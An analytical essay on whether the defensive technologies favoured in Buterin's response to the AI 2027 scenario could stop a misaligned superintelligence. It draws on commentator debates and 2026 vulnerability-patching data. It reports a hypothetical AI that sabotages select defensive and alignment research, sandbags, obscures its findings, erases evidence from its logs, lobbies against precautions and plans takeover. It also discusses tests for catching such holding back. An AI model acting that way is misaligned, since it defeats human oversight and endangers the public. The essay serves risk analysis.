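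OpenBrain's leaders believe they have already solved the alignment problem, so the company doesn't slow down to solve it. Kokotajlo accepts that academics or small companies might discover in 2028 how to make an aligned AI about as capable as a human. But he thinks this would come too late, and that Agent-5 might hinder them with new regulations and distractions.

His co-author Lifland replied that it matters more whether people learn to check an AI's goals. A reliable check would let them expose Agent-5 without first building a loyal AI of their own. Agent-4 has to understand how AI goals work to give Agent-5 the ones it wants, so the knowledge exists inside OpenBrain and the AIs have to hide it. In the story, Agent-4 hides it by explaining its research in needlessly confusing ways. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably keep such a secret, but an AI only somewhat better than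 humans might struggle to keep it for long.

### Neglected and spoiled defenses

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument under Kokotajlo's repost of the essay. He wrote that if one particular defense stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

A poor defense is more dangerous than none, because a city with bad virus sensors may feel safe. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI that designs a deadly virus and then supplies filters that stop every virus except that one. An ordinary filter would be hard to make so selective, because it catches particles by size and not by genetic sequence, but the software in a virus sensor could have this flaw. The city can test its filters with harmless particles, but only the attacker has the virus needed to test the sensors.

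Proofs would make some software harder for a misaligned AI to sabotage, since a proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof. But the commenter Thane Ruthenis didn't trust even mathematically verifiable tools from a hostile superintelligence. Ruthenis expected it to exploit bugs in the checker, or to design the tools so that people would misunderstand what they do.

A misaligned AI would need to sabotage only a little of the defensive work. The AI Futures Project says that Agent-4, in AI 2027, holds back only on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it and on the small fraction of alignment research that might solve the problem or reveal its plotting. Suppose it treated defenses the same way, and only two of 50 defensive projects threatened its plans. The other 48 could succeed brilliantly, and people would have good reason to think the AI was on their side.

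### Would anyone notice?

Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, doubted that an AI could hold back like this without giving itself away. If OpenBrain's staff caught it missing an insight it should have had, they could train away the behavior, and perhaps the misalignment too. He suggested that the staff, who would want to survive, test the AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts separately list their own 50. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence of misalignment.

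Kokotajlo replied by comparing OpenBrain's AIs to OpenAI, where he used to work. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing a concentration of power, he argued, they would spend some of the company's resources on better corporate governance and lobby to make it mandatory for all companies. He thought it quite plausible that OpenAI was pursuing none of the ten ideas that outside experts would rank highest for doing this. Yet few people see this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no strong consensus that a well-meaning company would pursue them. OpenBrain's AIs could likewise run many showy d/acc projects and leave out the ones that would stop them. Some employees would conclude that the AI was evil, but others would think its priorities were reasonable, if not quite their own, and the suspicious employees would never win enough support to act.

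Defenses can also go unbuilt when no AI is plotting anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, joined the discussion without having read Buterin's essay and objected to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody, before chatbot-induced psychosis appeared, had built an AI to talk people out of it.

An omission is stronger evidence of misalignment when an honest AI would rarely make the same one. Suppose the staff initially think there is a 20 percent chance that their AI is misaligned, and a misaligned AI would omit a certain project from its list 90 percent of the time. If an honest AI would omit it 45 percent of the time, the omission raises their estimate to only 33 percent. If an honest AI would omit it just 5 percent of the time, their estimate rises to 82 percent. Davidson's test therefore works best for projects that any competent researcher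 would name. A careful saboteur would list those projects and then do them badly, so the staff would also have to test the finished products.

Lukas Finnveden accepted the comparison with OpenAI, but he told Kokotajlo that while a few nonprofits would have little effect on the company, an overwhelming majority of civil society together with the American government would have a substantial one. He thought OpenBrain's position toward its own AIs was more like the second case. If the whole company supported d/acc and carried out Davidson's test, he expected this to put real pressure on the AIs.

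Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if all of OpenBrain backed d/acc and did not trust Agent-5. He had been imagining leaders who trust Agent-5 and worry about competitors, terrorists and China, with perhaps a few suspicious employees below them.

After this concession, the dispute is mostly about whether OpenBrain's leaders would distrust their AI in time, as they nearly do in the story. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, and the same test might work on defensive research. If copies with added noise designed better virus sensors than copies without it, the copies without it were probably holding back. But the joint committee already has this kind of evidence about alignment research when it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

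Kokotajlo expects that distrusting the AIs will become harder after that vote. In a related exchange about the armed forces, he agreed that the US could build up its military in a way that would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He thinks the US wouldn't do so, because it would lose time in the race with China by taking the precautions, the AIs' good behavior since late 2027 would seem to confirm that they are aligned, and the AIs would lobby against the precautions extremely well. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain was unlikely to put in the effort his test requires and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

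### Could earlier AIs do the work?

The AIs that come before Agent-4 could build some of the defenses. The AI Futures Project describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. Agent-3 is misaligned, but it mostly does what OpenBrain tells it and does not plot against the company. In Davidson's example, the staff even ask their question of Agent-1, which would have no plan to protect.

Agent-3 could do a great deal of defensive work. From March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. If OpenBrain used 1 percent of that labor for defensive software until Agent-4 arrived six months later, defenders would gain 7,500 programmer-years of work, or 375 times the labor that went into verifying seL4. Diverting that 1 percent would barely slow the company's research, because computing power for experiments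 is already a bottleneck and extra programmers add less and less.

Agent-3's work on defenses would need careful checking, because it tries to produce results that look good to OpenBrain, whether or not they are good. It sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull findings look exciting, and people need several days to check one day of its work. Software with proofs would be easier to check than a long report on which vaccines to develop. Agent-4 could also later tamper with any defense that still needed updates from OpenBrain.

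This weakens the claim that only plotting AIs could build the defenses, at least for software. OpenBrain would still have to choose to build them, and in AI 2027 it uses Agent-3 mainly to speed up its own research.

### What happens to the other companies?

If OpenBrain will not build the defenses, its competitors might, but Kokotajlo expects the first misaligned superintelligences to stop them during 2028, either by steering politicians toward a merger or by driving the other companies out of business with better products.

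The events of 2027 make the second method easy to believe. In July, other American companies release AIs that are nearly as good as the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is far better than any of them. Competitors push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then it has the president's support. In August, the White House prepares a plan to take over the competitors' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. It would do this under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president power over private industry for national defense.

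But OpenBrain's competitors are still large at that point. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, and all American companies together have 70 percent. That leaves OpenBrain's American competitors with 50 percent, two and a half times OpenBrain's share. They could run huge numbers of slightly weaker AIs, and most defensive work does not require the best AI in the world. Someone would have to take those computers away or get control of the AIs on them, and the race ending leaves out this step.

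The AI Futures Project later explored what might happen if OpenBrain had strong competitors. In its 2026 scenario, two companies start 2027 one month behind OpenBrain. When a leaked memo raises the alarm about OpenBrain's Agent-4, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the best model from Elaris Labs, to test each other's alignment. Within a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behavior. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

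In this scenario, a competitor supplies an AI that is independent of Agent-4 and good enough to examine it, which OpenBrain lacked in the original story. The new scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent, so the competitor isn't the only reason for the better outcome. The order doesn't get rid of Agent-4, which has secretly let Chinese hackers steal its weights.

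The companies merge in this story too. The third company, NeuroMorph, joins Elaris in October, and in November the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Fear of losing to China drives this merger, as it does in AI 2027, but here the power goes to the company whose AI looks more trustworthy. By July 2026 the group wanted to prevent such concentration, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 included spreading power across more companies and countries.

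### Would more companies mean more chances?

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost, Demski agreed that Buterin's argument needs many independent centers of power, but doubted that more companies would provide them. He wrote that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. He added that one AI can already act like another because its training data contains the other's output.

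The chance that at least one company produces an aligned AI depends heavily on whether the companies would fail for the same reason. Suppose each company has a 20 percent chance of success. If five companies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Suppose instead that there is a 70 percent chance that the standard training method is fatally flawed, in which case every company fails, and that if the method is sound, each company independently has a two in three chance of success. Each company's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is just under 30 percent, and adding more companies can't raise it above 30 percent.

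AI 2027 describes a flaw of this kind. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and any company that trains its AI the same way runs the same risk. DeepCent even builds on OpenBrain's work by further training the stolen Agent-2.

Variety in training methods would help more than a larger number of companies. In the 2026 scenario of the AI Futures Project, Elaris at first refuses to let its AI reason in long lists of numbers, as OpenBrain's does, because people can't read them. Elaris adopts a similar technique only after NeuroMorph's research helps it avoid the bad behavior seen in its earlier attempts. Its AI ends up looking more trustworthy than Agent-4. Several misaligned AIs with different goals might also help a defender, but only if they don't work together against humans.

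### How much does a six-month lead matter?

An aligned AI that exists but trails the leader may still fail to protect anyone. If an AI's capability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower. The same number of months can therefore mean very different things:

| Capability doubles every | 2-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
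|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 4 months | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.8x |
| 2 months | 2x | 2.8x | 8x |
| 1 month | 4x | 8x | 64x |

The top two rows use real doubling times from METR, which the AI Futures Project cites. METR found that the length of coding tasks AIs can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. The lower rows are guesses about a period when AIs do most AI research. The factors also depend on what is measured, since an AI that can handle tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as likely to win a conflict.

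In 2024, a year before he wrote about AI 2027, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, he said, even a slight advantage in power increases. Down a column of the table, a constant three-month lead would go from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 8 as the doubling time shrinks. He thought the worst case would be a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology or a hundredfold increase in computing power, because whoever made it could use it to find all the other improvements first. He doubted that several competitors would stay close to each other in such an unpredictable race. His argument supports Kokotajlo's worry more than it supports the optimism of Buterin's later essay.

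AI 2027 describes growth of this kind. In August 2027, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's 10-fold. If both kept that pace for a month, OpenBrain would make 25 months of progress at the ordinary rate and DeepCent would make 10, so the gap between them would grow by 15 months of ordinary progress.

Limits to progress would narrow the lead. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which ordinary research would run into physical limits and diminishing returns after five to ten years. At 100 times normal speed, AIs would reach the five-year point in about 18 days. A competitor working at 10 times normal speed would get there in six months and roughly catch up with the leader. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used those months to gain control.

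Kokotajlo considers a six-month delay too long and a three-month delay perhaps tolerable. He fears that the stronger AI would find a strategy the defenders hadn't thought of, or a way to sabotage their countermeasures. Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine because rolling out broad physical infrastructure and an AI takeover both take years. He concluded that people should be much happier with only one company solving alignment, and saw this as a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project.

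The two sides are partly talking about different doubling times. In AI 2027, a fully autonomous robot economy would take about a year to double. At that rate, a six-month head start gives only 1.4 times as many factories and robots, even if it gives an 8-fold or 64-fold lead in research. A six-month delay would also be a nuisance rather than a disaster for a program that spends three years installing filters and sensors.

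The lead matters more in politics. Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, and humans lose their last real chance of control around the end of that year. A competitor six months behind would have an equally capable AI in March 2028 at the earliest. By then Agent-5 has been advising cabinet officials and members of Congress for months, and could encourage them to shut the competitor down or hand its computers to OpenBrain. Davidson's argument is convincing if the competitor is still free to build things in 2028, but otherwise it may not matter that its filters would have taken only six months longer.

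### The cost of making an AI safe

Kokotajlo also expects the aligned AI to fall behind. Making an AI safe takes time and computing power and sometimes reduces its performance, a burden AI researchers call the alignment tax. He thinks this tax would set a company back by more than three months.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario has examples of both kinds of tradeoff. NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its computing power from 4 to 9 percent after one of its AIs causes four deaths in hospitals. Elaris gives up speed because its AI reasons in readable text, which is less efficient. Both companies fall further behind OpenBrain.

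If Kokotajlo is right that the safety tax is three months, his hopeful case is hard to reach. A company that starts one month behind the leader and spends three months on safety ends up four months behind, outside the range he considers tolerable. A leader with a two-month lead that does the same ends up a month behind its closest competitor. The company that started behind could stay close only if others also spent three months on safety, or if the tax became much smaller. Elaris lowers its tax by using NeuroMorph's research. Kokotajlo gave no calculation for his three-month figure, and the true figure could depend heavily on how freely companies share their safety methods.

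Scott Alexander's plan from November 2026 aims to let careful companies do safety work without falling behind, by first building a long lead and then using it for that work. It works only if the lead is longer than the time the safety work takes. Vitalik Buterin objected to the acceleration it requires, since a company would first have to build the dangerous AI as quickly as it could.

### How close was the race in late 2026?

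The real race looked closer than the one in AI 2027. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project saw a few companies competing for the lead, with none dominating as OpenBrain does in the scenario. Public evidence at the end of the year also suggested a close race. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026) called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, but he was still mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 because Astra had become less useful in many ways. One experienced user's preference is weak evidence, but he would probably have noticed if either company's public models were half a year behind.

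Companies outside this leading group were further back. Mowshowitz warned that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. That lead was roughly seven months, judging by the gap the AI Futures Project reported in mid-2026 between the best American and Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the best open-weight models probably trail by a similar amount. If capability doubles every four months, a seven-month lead makes the best models about 3.4 times as capable. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would make them 128 times as capable, and a city that relied on an open-weight model for its defenses would be much more vulnerable.

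These comparisons cover public models, and companies may have better ones. Anthropic, for example, was using Mythos Preview to find software flaws before the model was generally available. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 by May 2027, so anyone comparing public products would underestimate its lead by two generations. A real company could be six months ahead in private while its public models looked no better than its competitors'.

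## Would the defenses be in place in time?

Even an honest AI with plenty of computing power could only design the filters, sensors and secure software that Buterin describes. People would still have to pay for them, install them and keep them running. The spread of a technology from invention to everyday use, which economists call diffusion, often takes far longer than the invention did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed to this delay when he asked, under Kokotajlo's repost, why nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis. He added that even a disaster may not speed up the response. After Covid, he wrote, nobody shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, or invested massively in fast defenses.

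Covid is the better of his two examples. Hardly anyone expected the other, chatbots causing delusions, so people had little reason to prepare for it. By 2021 everyone knew what a pandemic could do, yet the American network that looks for unknown viruses in sewage still covers only 30 sites. The technology exists but lacks funding, and a smarter AI would not automatically fix that.

Buterin agrees that people today are slow and that many government offices still use pen and paper. But he expects that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can equip buildings with defenses by then. Kokotajlo accepts the point about speed and doubts only that a friendly AI would be close enough in strength to the leading one. Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if a friendly AI were that close.

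### Building quickly and getting permission

A labor shortage would not delay the defenders for long in AI 2027's world. Suppose a country has 100 million buildings and a robot needs two days to install filters and sensors in each. A million robots, one month's output of the scenario's factories in late 2028, would finish in 200 days.

The robots would need permission to enter, however. Homes, schools and offices are outside the special economic zones where the scenario's AIs can build freely, and millions of owners would have to agree to the work and decide who pays for it. AI 2027 includes a similar delay in its slow drug approvals. The commenter Viliam guessed that fewer than 1 percent of people would prepare for an attack, even if advanced technology made the equipment cheaper. Buterin wants publicly run AI projects partly so that the people in charge of infrastructure can use new capabilities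 quickly, but that would speed up work on water systems more than work on buildings whose landlords are reluctant.

Slow construction would delay the attacker too. Consensus-1 waits for a robot economy before it attacks. If that economy took three times as long to build, counting from the start of 2028, the attack would come in mid-2035 and defenders would have five more years. This is also why Tom Davidson thinks a defender could tolerate being six months behind.

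Defenders have to protect nearly all of a country's power stations and waterworks, though, because a successful attack on one power station may be enough to start a crisis. If 95 percent of these sites are secure and an attacker tries 100 of them at random, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent.

Killing almost everyone is different, since the attacker has to reach nearly the whole population. Diseases make this easy because people spread them to each other, but drones have to find their victims. Filters and sensors slow the spread of a disease even when many buildings lack them. Buterin's argument about speed is therefore reasonably strong for defenses that work when partly installed, but much weaker for systems in which an attacker needs only one gap.

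### What if institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that either the factories or the filters would appear so quickly. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. In their view, how soon AI affects society will depend more on changes in how people and organizations work than on AI's capabilities.

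Their position overlaps with both sides of the dispute. Like Buterin, they want to make society harder to damage, and they call such resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. But they also urge institutional reform, which would hardly be necessary if better technology spread by itself. If they are right, both AI 2027's robot economy and Buterin's defenses would take much longer to build.

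The argument works best while an AI still depends on people. A company has to reorganize before it can use AI well, and a government has to change its rules before it can hand over a factory. Once Consensus-1 has its own mines, factories and robots, it can keep growing even if no human organization changes.

Institutions also move at different speeds depending on what they fear. In AI 2027, the US and China give their AIs land and weapons within about a year because each is afraid of losing to the other. Air filters in schools would give neither country an advantage over the other. Slow institutions could therefore delay the defenses without delaying the attacker much, unless governments treated protection against disease as urgently as an arms race.

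### Glasswing

Software patching is the best real test of these arguments so far. A patch costs almost nothing to copy and needs no factory, and most computer owners want security. AI is also already very good at finding flaws, the first step in patching. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20 percent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026. If defenders struggle to patch software, they would probably struggle more to improve ventilation.

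Anthropic's Project Glasswing is also a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because it is a defense that began before the disaster. In April 2026 the company gave selected software makers and open-source developers early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the people who maintain each project.

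Vulnerability reports have accumulated much faster than fixes. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) keeps updating.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
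| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. In AI 2027, the attack comes less than three years after Agent-4 arrives.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, so some describe flaws that aren't real. Many reports were also recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling anyone.

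The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026) adds in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger lists another 4,866 that maintainers know about. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

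The count of 217 understates how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's count of 629, which includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even 629 is only about 12 percent of the flaws reported.

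### Who fixes the flaws?

AI models can find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, confirming 94 percent of those. Maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, must then fix the confirmed flaws.

In *Myths in R2Land*, the developer pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 bug reports by email at one in the morning. He maintains radare2, a program of more than a million lines, as a hobby and mostly alone. The project's policy is to publish and fix any known flaw within 24 hours. The reports were excellent, with instructions for reproducing each bug. He found no false alarms, but he still had to deal with all of the reports.

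Other maintainers have to spend much of their time rejecting reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. According to VulnCheck, he judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and that six described minor ones.

Organizations with more staff have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single version of Firefox, after about two months of work by more than 100 developers. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two totals aren't comparable, because these "issues" may be much less serious than the flaws in Firefox. But both organizations could assign paid engineers to the work, whereas a hobbyist using the same AI is left with a huge backlog. This fits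 the view that institutions determine how quickly defenses improve.

AI could also write the patches, but it has been less reliable at fixing flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. They varied the instructions, the tools and the accuracy of the information they gave the models. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added checks that passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause.

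Both companies have released stronger models since then, and six deliberately difficult cases are weak evidence about routine bugs, so patching may speed up soon. But a bad patch is a particular danger in the situation AI 2027 describes, because a misaligned AI could leave one route of attack open on purpose, and the maintainer might see only that the tests pass.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, showed how these delays add up. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the first took two years to fix.

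A developer noticed signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing something else. If a request used up its allowed memory at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit this but couldn't see how. It drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

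AI-assisted research ended the uncertainty on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. The foundation then made the fix its top priority, but the work still took 71 days, with people eventually working through weekends and around the clock.

The developers and researchers had agreed to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online, and PHP released the patches a day early, on 21 October. Someone may have known about the flaws before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October.

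Then everyone had to install the patches. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), people who ran servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether the update had worked. PHP is also built into old routers, storage devices and office equipment. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete.

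The damage seems to have been small at first. In the second week, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria knew of attempts against decoy servers but of no breaches. He thought people had been lucky, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and none of the public attack programs seemed to work. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and kept them private.

### Faster discovery helps attackers more

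A defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. The attacker can skip the last step. Suppose finding a flaw takes 12 months, writing the fix takes two and installing it everywhere takes three. The last two figures are realistic. PHP's fix took a little over two months, and Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

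If AI makes finding flaws 100 times faster and changes nothing else, the defender's total time falls from 17 months to about five. If an attacker needs 12 months to find the flaw and one month to write the attack, and AI makes both steps 100 times faster, the attacker's total falls from 13 months to four days. The attacker's lead over the defender therefore grows from four months to about five.

On these figures, defenders can still close the flaw in time if they get the AI more than five months before attackers do. The seven-month American lead over Chinese models in mid-2026 would be enough for a project like Glasswing, if organizations used all of it well. But in AI 2027, the attacker has the best bug finder before the defenders do.

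Anthropic has already concluded that keeping a software flaw secret delays attackers less than it used to. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. The company's reasons are that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, as happened with PHP, and that AI can help write fixes. The policy makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The software in Buterin's ventilation systems and virus sensors would probably qualify.

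### Why hasn't slow patching led to catastrophe?

People recorded more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the technology site Clubic reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at only about 1.4 percent. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

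Most unpatched flaws do no known harm, and defenders can protect themselves fairly well by fixing the most dangerous ones first. But when the total number of flaws doubles and the percentage exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to roughly 1,400.

Ordinary precautions also still work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks during the autumn of 2026. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This supports Buterin's belief that defense is possible, but also Yudkowsky's doubts, because the victims could have taken these precautions and did not.

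Rushing to patch flaws can also disrupt services. Within one week in mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported no evidence that the outages were connected or that cyberattacks had caused them. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. A hospital or a power company has good reason to test a patch before installing it, even though testing leaves the flaw open for longer.

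A superintelligent attacker would be able to exploit flaws outside the 1.4 percent. Today's attackers choose flaws that are easy to exploit and likely to pay. Sanabria's "tricky" PHP flaws might be easy for Consensus-1, and it could combine several minor flaws that no human attacker would bother with. It could also break in years before it meant to do any damage, so patching the flaw later would not remove it from the system.

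Most good security practice depends on a defender learning about a flaw and releasing a fix. If an attacker kept its discoveries to itself, there would be no patch to install, and people would have to secure their important systems in advance. The record of 2026 suggests that a few well-funded organizations could do this within months of getting the right tools, but it gives much less reason to expect the same of every city, hospital and water company by 2030.

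## Can a hardened target hold out against a smarter and richer attacker?

A hardened target is a system or place whose known weaknesses people have removed or protected in advance. Suppose a country finishes this work in time, with filtered air, virus sensors and verified software in every city. Buterin's critics think a superintelligence could still defeat it by attacking in a way nobody had prepared for or by sending a much larger army.

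### An attack nobody prepared for

Abram Demski, commenting under Kokotajlo's repost, thought Buterin was mistaken to assess the AI's possible weapons one at a time. He wrote that whatever method a misaligned superintelligence chose for killing people would probably be better than any specific plan humans can think of. Another commenter, Cody Albert, said that AI 2027 uses a bioweapon because it is easy to imagine, and that naming the method a superintelligence would actually choose would require thinking like one.

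Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone playing the best chess program can't predict its moves but can easily predict who will win. They also describe an Aztec soldier seeing a Spanish ship for the first time. He might expect the strangers to have better spears, but he wouldn't expect a stick that kills whoever it points at, because he knows nothing about gunpowder.

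Even experts who know about a new weapon can misjudge it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had also taught physics and chemistry.

If Demski is right, showing that the plague in AI 2027 would fail rules out only one method among many. His argument is stronger against narrow defenses, such as a vaccine for a particular virus, than against general ones. A mask that stops 99 percent of particles also stops 99 percent of a virus that nobody has imagined, though it doesn't protect against attacks that aren't airborne.

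### How far does the chess analogy go?

The chess analogy shows that people can be confident of a result without knowing how it will happen. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 1 percent, and the best chess programs are probably at least that far ahead of the best humans. Centuries of human practice don't close such a gap. Nielsen quotes the Go champion Ke Jie, who, after a version of the program AlphaGo had mastered the game, said that no human had touched "the edge of the truth of Go".

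But both chess players start with the same pieces. If one player has a king and a rook and the other has only a king, almost anyone who has learned the technique can win, even against a perfect opponent, who can only delay the loss.

The forecast therefore depends on which side has more resources. At the end of 2027 in the scenario, humans still control the armed forces and nearly all industry, so Agent-5 is brilliant but in a weak position. By 2030, Consensus-1 also has the factories, the robots and the trust of both governments.

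Skill has limits outside games too. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to have abilities that would seem almost magical today, but says that physics, economics and computational complexity will still constrain it. A cleverly designed drone still needs energy to fly. A hacker can't make a program do what a valid proof rules out, but can still attack anything the proof doesn't cover.

In another respect, the chess analogy is too optimistic, because chess players know all the rules of their game and nobody knows all the rules of biology or the human brain. An attacker that understands them better could do things the defenders believe are impossible. Nielsen also warns that there may be no equally good defense against a new weapon. Nuclear weapons, for example, are simple compared with a defense that could stop them all.

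### Buterin's dilemma

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin uses the AI's supposed abilities as an argument for defense. He cites the scenario's figure of 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they can't write code without dangerous flaws, he argues, superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* describes. If they can, secure software is possible and an AI can't count on hacking everyone's defenses.

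The first possibility looks absurd given how much thinking the copies could do. In a year, they could do as much as 240 billion people, about 30 times the world's population. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. The copies could do that much work in about three thousandths of a second if anyone could divide it that finely, which nobody could.

In the race ending, however, all the copies serve Consensus-1, and the dilemma binds only if some of them work for the defenders.

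Defenders wouldn't need many copies of the AI on their side. One in a million would be 100 copies, which could do the work of 240,000 people. That might be plenty for verifying a power grid's software, because a valid proof holds no matter how many copies the attacker has. But in a war, one robot in a million would be useless against the rest.

Demski's argument might also be weaker if the defenders had a loyal superintelligence, because it could look for unforeseen attacks before the enemy used them. It might find an attack without finding a defense, but people would at least know about the attack.

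### Could anything count against Demski's argument?

Demski's argument is hard to test because blocking one method of attack doesn't block the next. The commenter Gavin Runeblade suspected that debates about how an AI would attack are really about how much smarter than humans it would be. If so, listing defenses won't settle those debates.

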